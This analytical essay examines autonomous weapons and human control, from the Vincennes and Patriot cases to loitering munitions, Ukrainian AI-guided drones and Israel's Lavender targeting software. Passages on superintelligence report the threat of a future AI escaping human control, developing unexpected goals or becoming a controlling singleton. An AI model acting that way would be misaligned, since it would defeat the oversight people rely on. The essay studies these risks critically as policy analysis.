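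Part of the confusion seems to have come from a change in the airliner's track number. The system first tracked it as 4474, then automatically renumbered it 4131 and gave the old number to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. The captain did not know this. His officers told him the airliner was descending, and senior staff who could have checked its altitude did not. He fired four minutes after it first appeared on radar. Another American ship, the *Sides*, had the same radar data but no Aegis, and its captain held fire because the plane wasn't behaving like a combat aircraft.

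The *Vincennes* case is weak evidence against autonomy itself. The machine had the altitude right and people decided to fire, so a supporter of automation could cite the case too. Bode and Watts make a narrower claim from it, that a person can have the authority and even some time to decide, and still not understand what a complicated system is showing. The example of the *Sides* makes this plausible, although its captain, unlike the captain of the *Vincennes*, was not in a gun battle.

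Bode and Watts also examine two more recent airliner shootdowns, which support their case less well. In 2014 a Russian-made Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine, killing 298 people. The launcher had apparently been operating without its usual command vehicle and radar. In 2020 an Iranian crew using a Tor-M1 system shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing 176 people, after having about ten seconds to interpret the radar. Outsiders don't know for certain which mode either crew was using. Iran said its crew had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile, which suggests the system was in manual mode, because an airliner's flight would not match the computer's criteria for a cruise missile. These cases show how badly crews can identify aircraft in a crisis, but they provide very little evidence about weapons that select targets without human input.

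### Whether decades of use show that they are manageable

In a 2021 study, Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air-defence systems that at least 60 states have operated. Of these, 11 are short-range, 11 defend a wider area and 6 defend against ballistic missiles. For each system, they looked for the time between detecting a target and firing at it in automatic mode, and for the number of targets it could handle at once. At least five of the short-range systems reportedly needed about six seconds. Russia's S-400 needed nine or ten seconds and could engage up to 36 targets at once.

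They concluded that the operator's role is both minimal and "impossibly complex". The operator mostly watches, but must step in when the machine is wrong, after hours in which it was right. In 2004 an American general described the problem to Hawley's laboratory as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by a minute of panic. An operator who trusts the system too much will miss its mistakes, and one who trusts it too little may override it when it is right, as the crew of the *Vincennes* in effect did.

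The obvious objection is that armies have used autonomous weapons for a long time. CNAS (2021) traces American automation of air defence back to the 1950s, and notes that the United States later deployed weapons that were autonomous in every function of an engagement. Lord Houghton, a former head of the British armed forces, told the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that letting a machine decide is "a far better option" when time is short and bystanders are not at risk. He also recalled that the battlefield is full of flawed human decisions (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

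The objection has merit. Bode and Watts chose some of their 28 systems because they had shot down airliners, so the catalogue can't show how often such weapons fail. They also don't compare these systems with less automated ones doing the same job. Militaries have also learned from accidents, which is hard to reconcile with a mechanism that only reduces human control. The *Vincennes* shootdown led to seven years of research and a redesign of the Aegis displays. After 2003 the US Army required Patriot crews to get specific permission from the air force before engaging, which Hawley says effectively took the Patriot out of the fight against ballistic missiles.

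But a weapon's long record is reassuring only about the conditions in which it was used. Armies rarely publish failed tests, and many of these weapons spend years without facing an attack. The Patriot seemed to have a good record after 1991, partly because the official figures were wrong, and the army relied on it more because of that record. Hawley's comparison with Safeguard seems about right. The same logic could be acceptable at the edge of space in a nuclear war but a mistake in crowded skies over Kuwait. Decades of use therefore support keeping guns like the Phalanx at sea, but not extending the same thin supervision to weapons that move around and look for targets.

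### From guns that wait to aircraft that search

Bode and Watts next studied loitering munitions, which do exactly that. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023), published in collaboration with Article 36, draws on a catalogue of 24 of these weapons from around the world. The catalogue, *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023), covers their technical details, development and use. According to the University of Southern Denmark, Bode and Watts wanted to find out whether the development and use of such weapons since the 1980s had affected norms of human control.

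The user of a loitering munition knows less about what it will attack than a Phalanx crew does. PAX's *Increasing Complexity* (2023) describes the same trend across newer weapons. As these weapons become more mobile and recognise more kinds of target, their users may no longer know exactly where or when an attack will happen, or what might trigger it.

In a post for the Red Cross that June, Bode and Watts (2023) argued that loitering munitions used in several recent wars had already set "problematic precedents", and called for legally binding rules. But *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a policy brief that draws on the study, says people usually approve the weapons' attacks, though the weapons appear to have the potential to strike without anyone intervening.

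This complicates Bode's argument. If practice sets norms, and crews usually approve each strike, then practice should be setting a norm of crew approval. The concern must then be that approval is a formality, as it nearly was with the Tornado, or that armies will drop it when jamming or speed makes it inconvenient. Both are plausible, but to establish either, researchers would need to know what operators see and how long they have, which they can't learn from a catalogue of technical details.

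### Whether a rule should cover them

The remaining objection is political, since states may refuse to sign a treaty whose definition includes weapons that dozens of them already own. Noam Lubell, a law professor at Essex, told the Lords committee in March 2023 that it is very hard to write a definition that excludes existing systems. Many proposed definitions would include homing missiles in use since the 1980s, which he said "would complicate things". He preferred to skip the definition and clarify what the laws of war require of any weapon.

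Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, disagreed at the same hearing. She said her organisation's functional definition covers air defences on warships, protection systems on tanks and even mines. "It is not problematic that our definition captures current examples," she told the peers, because a weapon covered by the definition is not necessarily banned.

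The Red Cross would prohibit only two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects people cannot predict and limit, and those designed or used to attack people. It would restrict how long all the others operate, where, and against what kinds of target. Armies already limit many of them in these ways. Under such a treaty, a navy could keep its Phalanx, but a sentry gun that fired on people by itself would be illegal.

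This is a good answer to Lubell's worry about definitions, and it may lose fewer votes than he fears. But the Pentagon's definition already includes the Phalanx, and the United States still opposes binding rules, so a sensible definition alone won't bring the main owners of these weapons into a treaty.

Bode and Watts ask for more than the Red Cross does, and governments would be much less likely to accept it. They want the law to require three things of operators in specific targeting decisions: that they understand how the system picks targets and where it tends to fail, that they know enough about the situation, and that they can question the machine's choice. Nobody can do the third in six seconds, so taken literally, this would rule out the automatic mode on many short-range defences. A government whose ships depend on that mode would vote against it. The Red Cross's limits on time,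 place and target would let the government keep the mode, but for weapons like these they might do little more than write existing practice into law, which Bode has been warning against.

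## The case for debating weapons and AI that do not exist yet

If Bode is right that armies set the rules for weapons by using them, the best time to regulate a weapon is before any army has it. A navy that has relied on an automatic gun for forty years will resist a treaty that might ban it. The navy gives up much less by renouncing a weapon it has never bought, trained a crew on or built its defences around.

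Treaties also take a long time to negotiate. The CCW talks have gone on since 2014 without producing one, and in that time language models have appeared that can turn an order in ordinary English into a plan. Negotiators who discussed only the machines of 2014 would have left these models out.

Critics like Jeangène Vilmer reply that nobody can judge a weapon that doesn't exist. The usual answer is that states have already banned one weapon in advance.

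### The ban on blinding lasers

By the 1980s armies were using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. A laser can also burn the retina, and doctors can do very little to repair the damage. Sweden and Switzerland raised the problem at a Red Cross conference in 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross held meetings of medical, legal and military experts between 1989 and 1991.

Several governments resisted a ban. The US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser that targeted enemy optics and could also blind anyone looking through them. A Chinese state company offered a portable laser for sale and advertised its ability to injure eyes. Campaigners publicised these programmes in 1995, and that September the Pentagon announced it would not use lasers designed to blind people permanently. CCW members adopted the protocol in Vienna the next month, nine years after the Red Cross conference,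 and it took effect in 1998.

The protocol forbids states from using laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, or transferring them to anyone else. Its medical definition of permanent blindness includes a score on an eye chart. It allows lasers for other purposes, even if they sometimes blind people by accident. It does not forbid developing or manufacturing the banned kind.

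Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Fail Key Moral Legal Test* (2018) calls this ban a precedent for prohibiting fully autonomous weapons and attributes the ban largely to the Martens Clause, an old provision of the laws of war for cases that no treaty covers. The clause requires states to judge a new technology by the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch argues in its report on the clause that fully autonomous weapons would violate both.

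The ban on blinding lasers is a counterexample to Jeangène Vilmer's claim that a ban needs a record of victims. But engineers had already built the weapon, and one company had printed a brochure for it. The precedent supports banning a weapon just before armies field it, which is different from banning one that may be decades away.

The comparison with blinding lasers has other weaknesses. The protocol describes an injury, and everyone knows what blindness is. An autonomous weapon may kill with the same bullet as a rifle, and people object to how the decision to fire is made. Blinding lasers also had few defenders, because armies could give them up and keep all their other lasers. Autonomy is much more valuable, since it lets a ship stop a missile that no crew could react to in time. Dozens of countries already own automatic air defences, so it is too late to ban those in advance.

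Being hard to check is a less convincing difference between a ban on autonomous weapons and the protocol on blinding lasers. Inspectors can't see from the outside whether a drone's software lets it attack by itself. But the laser protocol is hard to check too, because a laser rangefinder can also damage eyes, and whether a laser is illegal depends on what its designers intended. States accepted that protocol without any system of inspections.

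### Human Rights Watch's argument

*Losing Humanity* (2012) brought the idea of an advance ban to a wide audience. Goose writes in *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons* that hardly anyone outside a small community of soldiers, scientists, ethicists and lawyers knew about the subject before then. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots followed in April 2013 and soon had about 50 member organisations in some two dozen countries. It wanted states to prohibit the development, production and use of the weapons, a broader ban than the laser protocol's.

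Human Rights Watch (2012) described fully autonomous weapons as "future weapons" and cited predictions by military and robotics experts that they could arrive within 20 to 30 years. It gave three main reasons for acting before then. The weapons could not meet the standards of the laws of war. They would lack the human qualities, such as compassion, that can stop a soldier from killing civilians even when the law doesn't. And the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for the harm they did would take away some of the law's power to deter.

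The first reason is a forecast about engineering that could turn out to be wrong. General Sir Chris Deverell, a former head of Britain's Joint Forces Command, told the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee in June 2023 that he could imagine a weapon that always identified its target correctly and struck it lawfully. He thought human control was essential for now because machines make mistakes, but he did not object in principle to letting a machine decide. He also complained that people compare new technology with perfection instead of with what soldiers do today.

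The second reason has a similar problem. Soldiers feel compassion, but they also panic and take revenge, and nobody knows whether replacing them with machines would do more good than harm.

The argument about responsibility is a better reason to act early, because it doesn't depend on how accurate the weapons become. Even a very accurate weapon will sometimes kill the wrong people. If the commander couldn't have foreseen the deaths and the programmer knew nothing about the attack, a court may find nobody to convict. A state could fix this without a ban by making commanders liable for whatever their weapons do. But it would have to pass that law before the first such deaths, since courts can't fairly punish people under a rule made afterwards.

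### Superintelligence in military debates

In the wider debate about AI, Miotti (2026) uses the same reasoning in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* to argue that governments should prohibit superintelligence now, without waiting for "another warning shot". The argument for acting early is much stronger here because states might not be able to legislate after a machine far cleverer than people had escaped their control, whereas they could still have banned lasers a year after an army had blinded a thousand people with them.

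This only helps if the danger is real and reasonably close, and people have been poor at forecasting that. Deverell told the peers that he had recently heard an Oxford academic predict that artificial general intelligence, which he took to mean AI better than people at any task, would arrive in five to seven years. He said that just before the language model GPT-3 appeared in 2020, people would have predicted 10, 15 or maybe 20 years.

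Zweibelson (2023) discussed superintelligence in *The Singleton Paradox*, in a journal published by the US Marine Corps University's press. He thinks armies discuss AI almost entirely in terms of immediate tactics and equipment, and that this may be "blinding institutions from greater disruption further afield". When he wrote, military audiences chuckled at the mention of killer robots, then moved on to business they considered more important.

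Zweibelson's subject is the *singleton*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a single authority that makes the decisions at the highest level of human organisation. A singleton could in principle be a government or a genetically enhanced person, but Zweibelson is mostly interested in a superintelligent AI. He distinguishes it from the singularity, which might produce a singleton but might also produce many rival machines or enhanced people. Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, isn't intelligent enough to be a singleton, because humans repeatedly outwit it.

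The paradox in the title is that a singleton might end war, or start a catastrophic one between those who have a singleton and those still trying to build one. It might also invent ways of fighting that no human could understand, so that officers in the loop would not know what they were approving.

Zweibelson calls much of the panic about robot overlords irrational and describes superintelligent singletons as "decades if not centuries away". To show that confident sceptics can be wrong, he cites a 1903 *New York Times* article that put the aeroplane up to ten million years in the future, a few weeks before the Wright brothers flew. This argument is weak, because people have also confidently predicted many machines that never arrived. His own claim about the quiz show *Jeopardy!* is a better example. He wrote that changing a single rule would eliminate IBM's champion program until programmers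 adjusted its code, but a current language model can read the new rule without any change to its code.

If nobody can comprehend what a singleton would do, armies can't plan for it, and debating its strategies would achieve little. The race to build one is easier to discuss. A government that believed its rival was about to get a decisive machine might attack first, even if the belief was false. Generals and diplomats could usefully think about that danger now, and it doesn't depend on anyone building a singleton.

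The peers in London focused more on law. At the 2023 hearing, Lord Houghton, the former head of the armed forces, said that a weapon using superintelligence would "patently" not be permissible on a battlefield, because its results would be beyond human comprehension. He was questioning witnesses as a committee member, so his remark was not expert evidence or a committee finding. Deverell replied that he wasn't familiar with "super-intelligence" as a separate category, and that AI better than people at everything was still a while away.

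The two men also had different reasons for wanting human control. Houghton thought people must be able to understand what a weapon does, while Deverell wanted someone there to catch its mistakes. If a superintelligent weapon made almost no mistakes but nobody could follow its reasoning, Deverell's reason would mostly disappear, but Houghton would still forbid the weapon. Existing law may not decide between them. Tsvetelina Van Benthem, an international lawyer at Oxford, told the same hearing that the terms "artificial intelligence", "autonomy" and "human control" do not appear specifically in the law of armed conflict. She said states could agree that they need human control but "fundamentally disagree" on what they mean by it.

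### What the United States and China said in November 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made by "SI", or "super intelligence". This is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement Bessent described was therefore not specifically about machines cleverer than people.

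In one interview, Bessent gave at least two versions of when humans should be involved. In the first, they should always be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes. In the second, they should be involved before anyone launches a "major military operation". The first version might require a sailor to approve every shot from a Phalanx gun, unless switching on the automatic mode counts as involvement. The second would not restrict the Phalanx or the Harpy, because people would already have decided to launch the operation in which the Harpy picked out a radar.

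China's written account doesn't mention a military agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua did not report that Trump agreed. Xi had used similar words at the White House in September. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Trump said after the Shenzhen meeting that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". But at the meeting itself, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

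Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the military agreement would work. The two leaders may well have agreed on something, but the evidence for the military part is an American official's spoken description.

Xi and Joe Biden had been clearer in November 2024, when they met in Lima. The White House said in a statement that both men wanted people, not AI, to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that China's official summary echoed it. The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) quotes Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, as saying that neither country had been about to hand its nuclear weapons over to AI. Both governments had therefore put a purely preventive commitment in writing.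 It was easy to make, since neither had to change anything, and it was a political statement rather than a treaty.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the difficulties of governing AI internationally, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026). One paragraph discusses both present weapons and a possible catastrophe. 青原 writes that armies are deploying autonomous combat platforms faster, that an algorithm's misjudgement could easily escalate a conflict, and that existing law fits such weapons poorly and leaves gaps in responsibility for war crimes. 青原 finds it even more alarming that the most advanced models show signs of escaping human constraints. In an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that people did not expect, and might even threaten human survival.

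According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But some may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. The phrase translated as "intelligence explosion" can also mean something looser, like a burst of intelligence.

The essay's practical advice is much milder than its warning. 青原 recommends long-term dialogue on limiting autonomous weapons, but wants countries to build trust first on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. This may be realistic, given 青原's view that distrust between the major powers is holding up talks on military AI. But it would also delay limits on the weapons, and 青原 complains that rules tend to come only after a risk has spread widely.

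### Whether looking ahead needs a definition of full autonomy

The Lima statement reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for people, whatever machines may become able to do, and it does so without defining AI or autonomy. The laser protocol identifies the weapons it bans by the injury they are designed to cause. Both rules can apply to a technology that nobody has invented yet, because neither depends on how the technology works.

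A ban on a class of machines needs a definition, and a government can write one so narrow that it excludes almost everything, as Breaking Defense pointed out about China's definition. But the definition doesn't have to mention full autonomy. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes its subject as weapons that select and engage targets "based on sensor processing rather than human inputs". That description covers a Harpy as well as more advanced weapons that do the same job.

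### One rule for present and future weapons

Bode complains that talk of future weapons draws attention away from present ones, and Zweibelson complains of the reverse. Both could be right, because she was watching diplomats in Geneva and he was writing about officers. A debate can also cover both subjects. Houghton asked the witnesses how much control a person must keep over both a ship's self-defence system and a superintelligent weapon.

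The Red Cross's proposal to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people can't predict and limit could cover both future weapons and those already in use. Houghton's superintelligent weapon would fail this test without anyone having to define superintelligence. A Phalanx at sea would normally pass, while the result for a Harpy would depend on how large an area it searched, for how long, and what its crew knew about the radars there.

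A rule that merely requires human involvement would be much weaker. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 were involved, but could hardly check what the computer told them. An officer approving a battle plan from a far more intelligent machine would be in the same position. Better information might have saved the Tornado, but it wouldn't help the officer if no one could understand the plan's reasoning. The only safe rule might then be not to use the machine for such decisions.

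Rules about weapons also can't deal with the danger that worries Miotti. The laser protocol and the Lima statement limit what states may do with a technology, but neither stops anyone from building it. If a superintelligent system escaped human control while a company was still testing it, a treaty on autonomous weapons would not apply, because no army would have deployed the system.

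## How autonomous the weapons used in recent wars are

Ships' guns and radar-hunting aircraft have picked their own targets for decades, but those targets were missiles and radars. The neglect objection becomes more urgent if armies now let machines pick people, vehicles and buildings on land. News reports have claimed that this has happened in Libya and Ukraine, and have made a related claim about Gaza, but the quality of the evidence varies widely.

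### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2020 the forces of Libya's UN-backed government, using Turkish weapons, broke out of Tripoli and drove back the troops of a rival commander, Khalifa Haftar. A year later, a UN Panel of Experts reported that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating soldiers. The panel added that the programming of these weapons let them attack without a data link to an operator. Rešlová reprints the passage in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, written for the Red Cross's online casebook.

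The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives on its target and explodes. A person can fly it, or it can steer itself with a camera. Its maker, STM, advertised machine-learning software that could respond to "stationary or mobile targets (i.e. vehicle, person etc.)".

Headlines soon announced that killer robots might have hunted people for the first time. The panel had claimed less than that:

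- It wrote "or" between the ordinary drones and the Kargu-2, so the passage doesn't establish which of them attacked whom.
- A weapon that can attack without a radio link may still have had one, and "remotely engaged" rather suggests an operator.
- It didn't say that a Kargu-2 killed anyone. The Verge, in an article that Rešlová also reprints, wrote that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" as a result, but in the panel's text those words seem to refer to their Pantsir air-defence systems.

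Specialists read the passage differently. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told The Verge that it "heavily implies" the Kargu-2 used machine learning in the attack. Jack McDonald, of King's College London, said the drone could work autonomously but "we don't necessarily know if it was." He pointed out that the same fighting also involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it harder to attribute casualties to one weapon.

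STM denied the story in 2021, the trade publisher Shephard Media reported in *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Federico Borsari, who writes on military technology for the think tank CEPA, says the company later explained that the drone's software finds and tracks targets but a person has to order the attack. An engineer who had worked directly on the Kargu told Borsari the same thing privately in Istanbul in October 2023.

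The engineer would know how the software works. But he is anonymous and helped build the product, and what he said in 2023 doesn't establish which software the drones carried in 2020. STM also had reasons to sound impressive to buyers and cautious to everyone else. The denials make the story less likely but don't disprove it.

Moudden (2026), in *Tuer sans décider*, notes that no investigation has yet settled how autonomous the weapons used in recent wars are. A drone attacking by itself looks the same as one with a pilot, because they differ only in a few lines of code. Moudden concludes that nobody can now tell, even afterwards, whether a person or a machine decided to kill. That is too pessimistic, since investigators who recover a drone's computer can sometimes read the code.

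In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor at Exeter, argued that whether the drone could operate within the law matters more than whether this was the first killing by an unsupervised machine. Retreating soldiers may be wounded or trying to surrender, and attacking them would then be illegal. If a commander knew that the drone couldn't recognise such people and sent it anyway, that might amount to ordering that no one be spared. Nasu's question is the better one, but the answer depends partly on whether the drone was supervised, because an operator watching the video might have seen a soldier surrender.

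### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Most of the "AI drones" in Ukraine do something much more limited than the headlines about Libya described. They use *terminal guidance*, which takes over at the end of an attack:

1. A pilot flies the drone by radio and watches the picture from its camera.
2. The pilot finds a target, such as a truck, and locks the software onto it.
3. Close to the target, enemy jamming drowns out the radio signal.
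4. The onboard computer keeps the truck in view and steers the drone into it. Litnarovych (2026), in *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets*, puts this last phase at several hundred metres.

The Pentagon would call this weapon semi-autonomous because a person chose the truck. But once the link is lost, the pilot can't call off the attack if a bus pulls up beside the truck.

A drone that finds its own target differs at the second step. Its users give it an area and a type of object, and the software picks the particular truck. It may need no new hardware, since the camera and computer that follow a truck can also look for one. The difference between the two kinds of drone can be small, as the Ukrainian defence ministry's description of its long-range drones shows. According to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), these drones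 work out their position by comparing roads and rivers with stored satellite images, then switch from manual to autonomous control for the final approach, when the software analyses live video to identify military equipment. The description doesn't make clear whether a person or the software makes the final choice of which vehicle to hit.

Jamming is the main reason for adding AI guidance to drones. In 2024 an unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters that the hit rate of manually flown drones had fallen to between 30 and 50 per cent, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated the number of Ukrainian drones with AI guidance at about 10,000, though it might be much higher. She thought the armed forces wanted to raise the share of such drones in their purchases from 0.5 per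 cent to at least half in 2025, or about a million drones. By her estimate, each would be three or four times as likely to hit its target as a remote-controlled drone.

These figures are rough. Four times the official's lower hit rate of 30 per cent would be 120 per cent, so Bondar is probably comparing against drones that missed far more often. The million was an ambition, so it doesn't show how many Ukraine bought.

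Pilots' accounts vary too. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot who goes by "Mex" described a 20-kilometre strike on what looked like a Russian tank. He said that without the guidance, "we simply could not hit it". Another pilot, whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and worked poorly against moving vehicles. Both accounts may be accurate for the equipment each pilot had.

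The technology has spread since then. Trench Art, a website that covers the war, dates its large-scale use on short-range quadcopters to 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones to 2026. One of these fixed-wing drones is the Hornet, an American-made loitering munition that can fly more than 200 kilometres. A defence source told the military publisher Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets against targets inside Russia over three months in the summer of 2026 (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). That is as many drones of one type as Bondar had counted with AI guidance in total.

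The same source said that most of the Hornet strikes used "AI guidance and targeting". According to Janes' own reference work, the drone can detect, track and engage targets autonomously. If the software does all three without human approval, the Hornet is an autonomous weapon in the functional sense, and Ukraine has used it thousands of times.

But a list of what a weapon can do doesn't show how crews use it. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* quotes a Russian military blogger as saying that the Hornet usually flies along a road at about 200 metres, identifies its target and attacks. Someone on the ground can't tell whether a pilot is watching. The Ukrainian corps that flies the drone wrote that "Strike UAV pilots are targeting Russian logistics", which suggests that people choose at least some of the trucks.

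A Russian security source told the state news agency Tass in September 2026 that most of the Ukrainian drones reaching Russia fly autonomously, by which the source meant that they follow pre-programmed routes. These drones navigate autonomously to a destination that someone chose before take-off.

### Drones that find their own targets

Two research institutes found little sign of self-targeting drones in their 2025 studies of the war in Ukraine. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* concluded that AI did separate jobs, such as recognising and tracking targets, but the systems typically did not find, select and attack targets by themselves. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* described both armies as adding limited AI functions as a step towards drones run entirely by AI.

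In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence claimed that Russia's V2U drones in the Sumy region searched for and selected targets themselves. This appears in the OECD's *Russian V2U AI-Powered Strike Drone Deployed in Ukraine* (2025), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents. The claim comes from one side in the war and doesn't describe a particular attack.

A more dramatic claim concerns Ukraine's own forces. In June, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported on a test from two years earlier. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, said that ten quadcopters had gone to the front in a "Terminator mode", programmed to destroy whatever they found in a given area. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar. The drones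 sent back no video and nobody could contact them. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." His company has not repeated the test.

If this happened as he described it, it is the clearest case so far, because the drones chose people as targets and nobody approved the attacks or could have stopped them. They would also have met every condition in China's definition of an unacceptable weapon except, probably, the one about learning.

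But according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, the account comes from a drone seller who spoke two years later at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Small Wars Journal rightly qualifies the claim with "if confirmed".

The best-documented case is a Russian attack on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. In the *New York Times* investigation *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reconstructs the attack from interviews with Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team. The Russians had programmed a small Molniya drone to fly to the station. Once close, it was supposed to pick out an object it had been trained to recognise, most likely a propane tank. It hit a wall on the way in and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men.

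Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, lists several reasons the investigators had to think that no pilot was involved. The Molniyas carried cameras but had no antennas, and none of the group of about six was transmitting. They contained Nvidia minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars. The computer from the fatal drone was not encrypted, so the investigators could see its stored images of the terrain and examine its code. They said the code showed what kinds of objects the drone had learned to attack.

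The missing antenna rules out the usual kind of terminal guidance, in which a pilot chooses the target by radio during the flight, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. The code does suggest that the machine chose among objects, but readers have to take the Ukrainian experts' word for it. Officials showed reporters two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers inside were its own, but the article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

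Even if the experts are right, whether the drone was "fully autonomous" depends on the definition. The Russians chose one petrol station, and the drone only had to choose something within it. A lawyer could argue that the tanks at one station are a "specific target group", which would make the drone semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The Red Cross's definition fits better. It covers weapons that are triggered when something in their surroundings matches a "target profile", a general description of a type of target, so the user doesn't choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack.

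The attack is still serious. In 2021 the Red Cross could still say that armies mostly used autonomous weapons against military objects, in places without civilians and under close supervision. The attack on a petrol station in a city met none of those conditions. But people chose the target, and a drone flying to fixed coordinates could have hit the same wall.

According to Ukraine, Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov told the newspaper that Ukraine does the same in occupied Crimea. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests. On 2 December, Russia attacked Kyiv with drones that guide themselves. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, adds that some Russian designs can also find, select and strike targets without an operator, though this does not mean that the drones over Kyiv did so. President Zelenskyy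 has warned that AI could be leading battlefield decisions as soon as 2027, according to Kakissis (2026), in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*.

### Lavender and other software that proposes targets

In Gaza the argument has been about *decision-support systems*, which propose targets or actions to a person, who formally decides. These systems don't fire weapons themselves. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an article in the Israeli magazine +972, described one such program, relying on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to generate targets.

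By these officers' account and later reporting, Lavender worked roughly like this:

1. Intelligence staff chose characteristics that they associated with militants.
2. The software gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100, depending on how many of the characteristics each person matched.
3. People with high scores went on a list of potential targets.
4. An officer checked a name and approved it.
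5. Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", signalled when the person had gone home, and the air force bombed the house.

*Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) explains why the definition of a suspect matters so much. If staff define a suspect as a man of fighting age with some connection to anyone in Hamas's political or administrative apparatus, the software will find a great many people, and most of the results will be of little use in judging whether a person is a lawful target. The officers alleged that Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, loosened the criteria in the first weeks of the war. A related program, Gospel, proposed buildings as targets.

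Abraham reported that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. One officer said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly to check that the target was a man. The officers said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. According to Ynetnews, that figure came from the intelligence unit's own random sampling.

If the error rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it would not have been militants. At 20 seconds each, one officer working around the clock could have approved all 37,000 names in about nine days. Checking a person's sex would catch hardly any of the mistakes, because a man wrongly listed for his associations would still pass. These figures don't show how many people on the list the army attacked.

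The Israeli military, the IDF, rejected the description in a statement to *The Guardian*. It said Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives it could attack. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that its procedures require a separate assessment of the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians.

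Elliott thinks the two accounts are partly compatible, since the military describes how the process is supposed to work and the officers describe what happened when they were in a hurry. That seems plausible, because the statement sets out what the directives require and doesn't mention how long the checks took. But the two sides still disagree about the software itself, because a score for how closely someone resembles a militant is the kind of prediction the military denies making.

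Elliott's other evidence of haste is the air force's announcement that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. He guesses that about ten military lawyers were on duty at a time and doubts that they could have reviewed the targets properly. If they had shared the work evenly, each would have had about 17 minutes per target, which is short for an attack on a family's home but far more than 20 seconds. Cox, a former military lawyer, replied under the article that the law doesn't require a lawyer to review every target, and that scholars should treat anonymous sources with extreme caution. He added that such software can reduce harm to civilians.

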